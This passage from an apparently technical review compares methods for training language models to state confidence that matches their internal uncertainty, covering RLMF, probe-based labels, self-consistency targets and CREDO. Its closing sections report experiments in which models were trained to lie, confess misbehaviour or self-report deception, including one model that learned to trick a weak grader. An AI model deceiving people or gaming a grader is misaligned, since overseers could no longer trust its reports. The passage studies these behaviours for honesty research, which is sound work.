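| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that factual calibration can harm faithfulness. That may be right, but the reported drop is suspiciously large. For a response with one assertion and internal confidence *v*, the lowest possible *F* is the smaller of *v* and 1 − *v*, which averages 0.25 over a full set of bins. Scores near 0.12 suggest that many bins were empty and counted as zero. The low SAR scores may also have more to do with how SAR estimates uncertainty than with how the models worded their answers.

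The study left out fine-tuning methods, so it provides no direct evidence about models trained with rewards like RLCR. Its better-supported finding is that the two kinds of calibration are only loosely related. Across datasets, the correlation between a model's faithfulness and its ECE ranged from −0.31 to 0.58.

### Reinforcement learning on agreement across samples

A reward can include faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called RLMF in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They first fine-tuned models to write a numerical confidence after each sentence. During reinforcement learning, they sampled several answers to each question and used the agreement among them to estimate the model's internal confidence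 in each sentence. The reward combined faithfulness, measured against this estimate, with terms for correctness, factual calibration and format.

RLMF adds a further step in which the model predicts how faithful its own response is. If *F*gold is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the internal estimate, and *F*pred is the model's prediction of that share, the accuracy of the prediction is

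$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When a response has above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*, so the response counts up to twice as much if the model also predicted its faithfulness correctly.

The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They used a revised faithfulness score that averages only over the range of internal confidence a model uses, which avoids empty bins.

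| Training | Faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | Brier score, Llama 3.1 8B | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B | Brier score, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Reinforcement learning without the *Z* factor | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. A model can still get a high revised score by always reporting the same confidence. If its internal confidence was spread between 50% and 100%, for example, it would get 0.875 by always writing 75%. But on PopQA the trained models were about equally faithful at every level of internal confidence, which a model that always reported the same number could not be.

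The Brier scores in the table compare the internal estimate with correctness, so they don't measure how well the model's stated confidence matches outcomes. They do suggest that training changed more than the stated confidence. The internal estimate comes from the model's current samples, so a model can earn the faithfulness reward by changing its stated confidence or by changing how consistently it gives an answer. In the second case, its credence has changed. The reward terms for correctness and factual calibration also encourage that change, so we can't attribute any of these results to the faithfulness term alone.

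### Copying a probe into stated confidence

Another approach takes the target from the network's activations. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a probe to the activations of a reasoning model just before it writes its answer. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, scored each response with the probe and replaced the model's stated confidence with that score, changing no other text. A second language model discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the number. They fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited responses, so that the new model writes the number itself without the probe.

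They compared the probe's scores with other training labels, including the model's success rate over its samples and how often its samples agreed with the answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and on three other sets of factual questions.

| Training label | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
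| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Success rate | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe score | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe score averaged over each question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Correctness (ConfTuner) | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

The probe had learned from correctness labels, so its score estimates success rather than credence. The label is new in that it contains only the information about success that the probe could find in the activations. The raw success rate was a more accurate label but trained a worse model. To find out why, Xi and colleagues ranked the training responses by the probe's scores but took the label values from the success rates, which lowered ECE on the other datasets to 0.145. Combining the success rate's ranking with the probe's values left ECE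 at 0.233. They suggest that a model can learn to reproduce a ranking that its own state encodes, but can only memorize the rest of the variation in its success rate, question by question.

This explanation supports the idea that training can connect a report to an internal state, but that state seems closer to familiarity with the question than to credence in the answer. Among different answers to the same question, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.65, and averaging its scores over each question improved the trained model. Starting from the version whose activations the probe had read gave slightly worse calibration on the other datasets (ECE 0.135) than starting from the base version. If the model were learning to read its own state, we might have expected the first version to do better, though the two have much in common.

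### Training on repeated answers

Developers can train on a model's repeated answers to the same question instead of its activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 4B, after preregistering the design and success criteria. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The training label for each question was 5% if none of the ten answers was right, 95% if all were right, and a value in between otherwise. The paper calls this a self-consistency target, but the label depends on how many answers are correct, so it is closer to the success rates Lin and colleagues used than to agreement alone.

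The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that training would not teach it wrong answers. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Almost all the labels for the remaining questions were close to 95%, so the model could fit them by writing "95%" every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on the same labels in shuffled order stayed at 0.501. The new model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% on nearly every question. It was right on 22.3% of the questions it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%. It therefore separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its confidence was far too extreme, with an implied ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was 49.7%, so the training had again changed the answers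 as well as the reports. The model had always or never been right on 85% of the training questions, so it may have learned surface features of those two groups. The result also comes from a single run on one small model.

Training can also use agreement first and correctness second. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to predict how often 20 samples agree with its main answer, using about 560,000 questions and no correctness labels. It then trains the model on its success rate on 1,000 labelled questions. A small added output layer computes the confidence from the network's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five datasets like the training questions and five others.

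| Source of confidence | Training datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples, no training | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Trained on agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Trained on 1,000 labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Trained on agreement, then 1,000 labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Trained on 560,000 labels only | 0.862 | 0.858 |

After the first stage, the model's prediction of how much its answers would agree was almost as useful as measuring agreement across 20 sampled answers. This stage also greatly reduced the number of labels needed. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the two-stage method did better than training on labels alone, even when both used all 560,000 labels. Ni and colleagues attribute this to learning from the model's internal signals at scale.

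The second stage must have done more than calibrate the confidence that the first stage elicits, which is how they describe it. Changing confidence values without changing their order can't change AUROC within a dataset, yet the average AUROC rose by 0.13 on the training datasets. The network therefore learned from the labels to use information that agreement didn't contain.

### Reading a probability instead of sampling a number

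Part of the gap between a model's reported confidence and its internal state may come from having to write a number. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that sampling the number adds noise. If the best report is 80% and a model writes 60% half the time and 100% the other half, its average Brier penalty is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 80%. Sampling also prevents training from using the exact gradient of the penalty, because a sampled number doesn't change smoothly with the weights.

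Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low, and takes the confidence from the scores *z* that the network gives them at a fixed point after the answer:

$$c_{\text{read}} = \frac{p(H)}{p(H)+p(L)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

This value is differentiable, so training can adjust it directly. The target mixes whether the answer was right with the model's success rate over its sampled answers to the same question. When Qwen3-8B was trained on programming and tested on mathematics, its ECE was 0.117 with CREDO, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.205 with DCPO.

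Fan and colleagues also replaced the confidence number that each of the other models wrote with an average of the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For a model trained only for correctness, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864, while ECE hardly changed. A model's probabilities over digits can therefore contain information that is missing from the number it writes.

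A readout of this kind changes how the network outputs its confidence, but training still compares that confidence with the same target. The two tokens get their meaning from correctness labels during training. CREDO can therefore match outputs as well as any written number can, unless developers give it a different target.

### Matching the proxy

A reward for agreement changes the incentives. If agreement across samples measures the credence perfectly in the earlier example with famous and obscure subjects, reporting the credence leaves no gap between the report and the measured agreement. The subject rule, which reports 80% or 50%, leaves an average squared gap of 0.04. The credence had the same advantage under a Brier reward for correctness, but the labels here are less noisy because each one gives the credence directly instead of a 1 or a 0.

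Rewarding agreement with internal uncertainty reverses the incentive on the misconceptions, where the credence is 0.9 and the success rate is 30%. Reporting 30% now scores 0.36 worse than reporting the credence, whereas it scored 0.36 better when outcomes were rewarded.

But this reward, like the others, doesn't depend on how the network produces the report. A network can score well by learning which kinds of question make its answers vary, without reading its credence in any particular answer. Such a network is still only learning to match a target, which is now the proxy instead of the correctness label.

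One of Ni and colleagues' results fits either account. When they measured agreement with only two samples per question, the labels had an AUROC of 0.680, but the model trained on them reached 0.707. The model could improve on noisy labels by averaging over questions it treats alike, or by reading an internal state that determines how much its answers vary.

Models also learn the proxy's errors. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, the probe's score was much higher than the agreement across samples on 13% of questions. On those questions, agreement underestimated accuracy by an average of 0.38, and the model trained on agreement reproduced the error.

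The choice of proxy matters because different proxies give different results. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive reasoning models sounded and compared this with different estimates of internal confidence. Across responses, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with one from repeated sampling. Rewarding agreement with one of these estimates could therefore produce a model that looks unfaithful when measured by the other. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal to put into words.

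### Faithful reports of confident errors

Even if credence could be measured perfectly, reporting it faithfully would still conflict with accuracy, because a model that is sure of a false answer would report high confidence in it. The 20 misconceptions were one example, and the conflict can be much worse on real datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agreement among Qwen2.5-7B's samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.55. Training on agreement gave an AUROC of 0.54, and adding 1,000 correctness labels raised it to 0.82. A faithful report of agreement would have been nearly useless for deciding which of these answers to check, while the report trained with correctness labels was useful because it departed from agreement.

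Xi and colleagues looked for confident errors by asking the same multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, confidence from every source stayed high, at 0.65 to 0.89, with the probe averaging 0.67. Training the probe on correctness labels had not enabled it to recognize these errors, so a model trained to copy the probe couldn't recognize them either.

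Developers might try to get both properties by combining the rewards. Let *w* be the weight on a squared penalty for departing from the credence *c*, and 1 − *w* the weight on the Brier penalty, with *p* again for the answer's chance of being right. The best report is then

$$r^* = w\,c + (1-w)\,p$$

If the reward weights faithfulness and calibration equally, the best report on a misconception is 60%, halfway between the model's 90% credence and its 30% accuracy. The model can satisfy both terms only if its credence falls to 30%. A combined reward such as RLMF's therefore favours lowering the model's credence wherever it is confidently wrong. This may be the best outcome for a user, but the model would then be reporting a belief that the reward had helped to create.

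Liu and colleagues regard the trade-off as inherent and leave developers to decide which kind of calibration an application needs. In their experiment, Llama was more faithful with RLMF's *Z* factor than without it, but its internal confidence had a worse Brier score. Qwen improved on both measures, so the two goals don't always conflict in practice.

### Training reports that are already honest

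Experiments on honesty suggest that the choice of training cases matters as well as the target. Several groups have trained models to report their own deceptive behaviour, hoping to make them more honest in other settings. This may work only if the training includes cases in which the model would otherwise lie. A model that already answers "elephants" when asked whether mice or elephants are larger won't become more honest from being trained on that answer.

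In an experiment at Anthropic, training on honest self-reports raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings. In three of them, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about some fact, and the honesty training covered unrelated topics. Another group trained a model to lie in half of its first replies and always admit the truth in its second replies. When they left out the training to lie, the training to admit the truth had almost no effect on later tests, because the model's second replies had been honest every time even before training.

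The Anthropic researchers also tried to create a separate part of the response that would be honest even when the main answer was not. This worked no better than training the ordinary answers to be honest and adding the special format afterwards, and the separate part contained lies about the same facts as the main answer. Confidence training may fail in the same way, because it also depends on one part of a response being reliable when another part is wrong.

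OpenAI's researchers trained a model to confess to misbehaviour after answering, and its confessions improved somewhat. In the cases they analysed, neither the original nor the trained model had deliberately left anything out, so the confessions may have become more thorough rather than more honest. The researchers think honesty may have improved too. In one test, a model learned to trick a weak grader but came to confess this almost every time. However, they did not repeat that test without the confession training, so they can't tell how often the model would have confessed anyway.

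The argument applies only partly to confidence. Cases to correct are easy to find, since the stated confidence of released models rarely matches any estimate of their internal confidence. But a liar knows the truth and withholds it, whereas an overconfident model's credence may not be connected to the number it writes. Training might connect the two, or it might teach the model to guess the number better, much as confession training may have taught thoroughness.

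Training on a question can teach the model to report its credence only if doing so gives a different number from a rule based on cues. Even then, labels based on correctness favour the credence only where it predicts success better than the cues do, and on misconceptions they favour the cues. Labels based on agreement favour the credence wherever the two numbers differ, as long as agreement follows the credence.

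Cacioli's failed experiment closely resembles training on reports that are already honest. Before training, Gemma gave its highest confidence on 97.7% of questions, and the target was 95% for nearly all the questions in the filtered training set. Training repeated the report Gemma already gave, on questions where that report was right, and its confidence became no more informative. The AUROC rose only when the training set included the questions Gemma had been confidently getting wrong.
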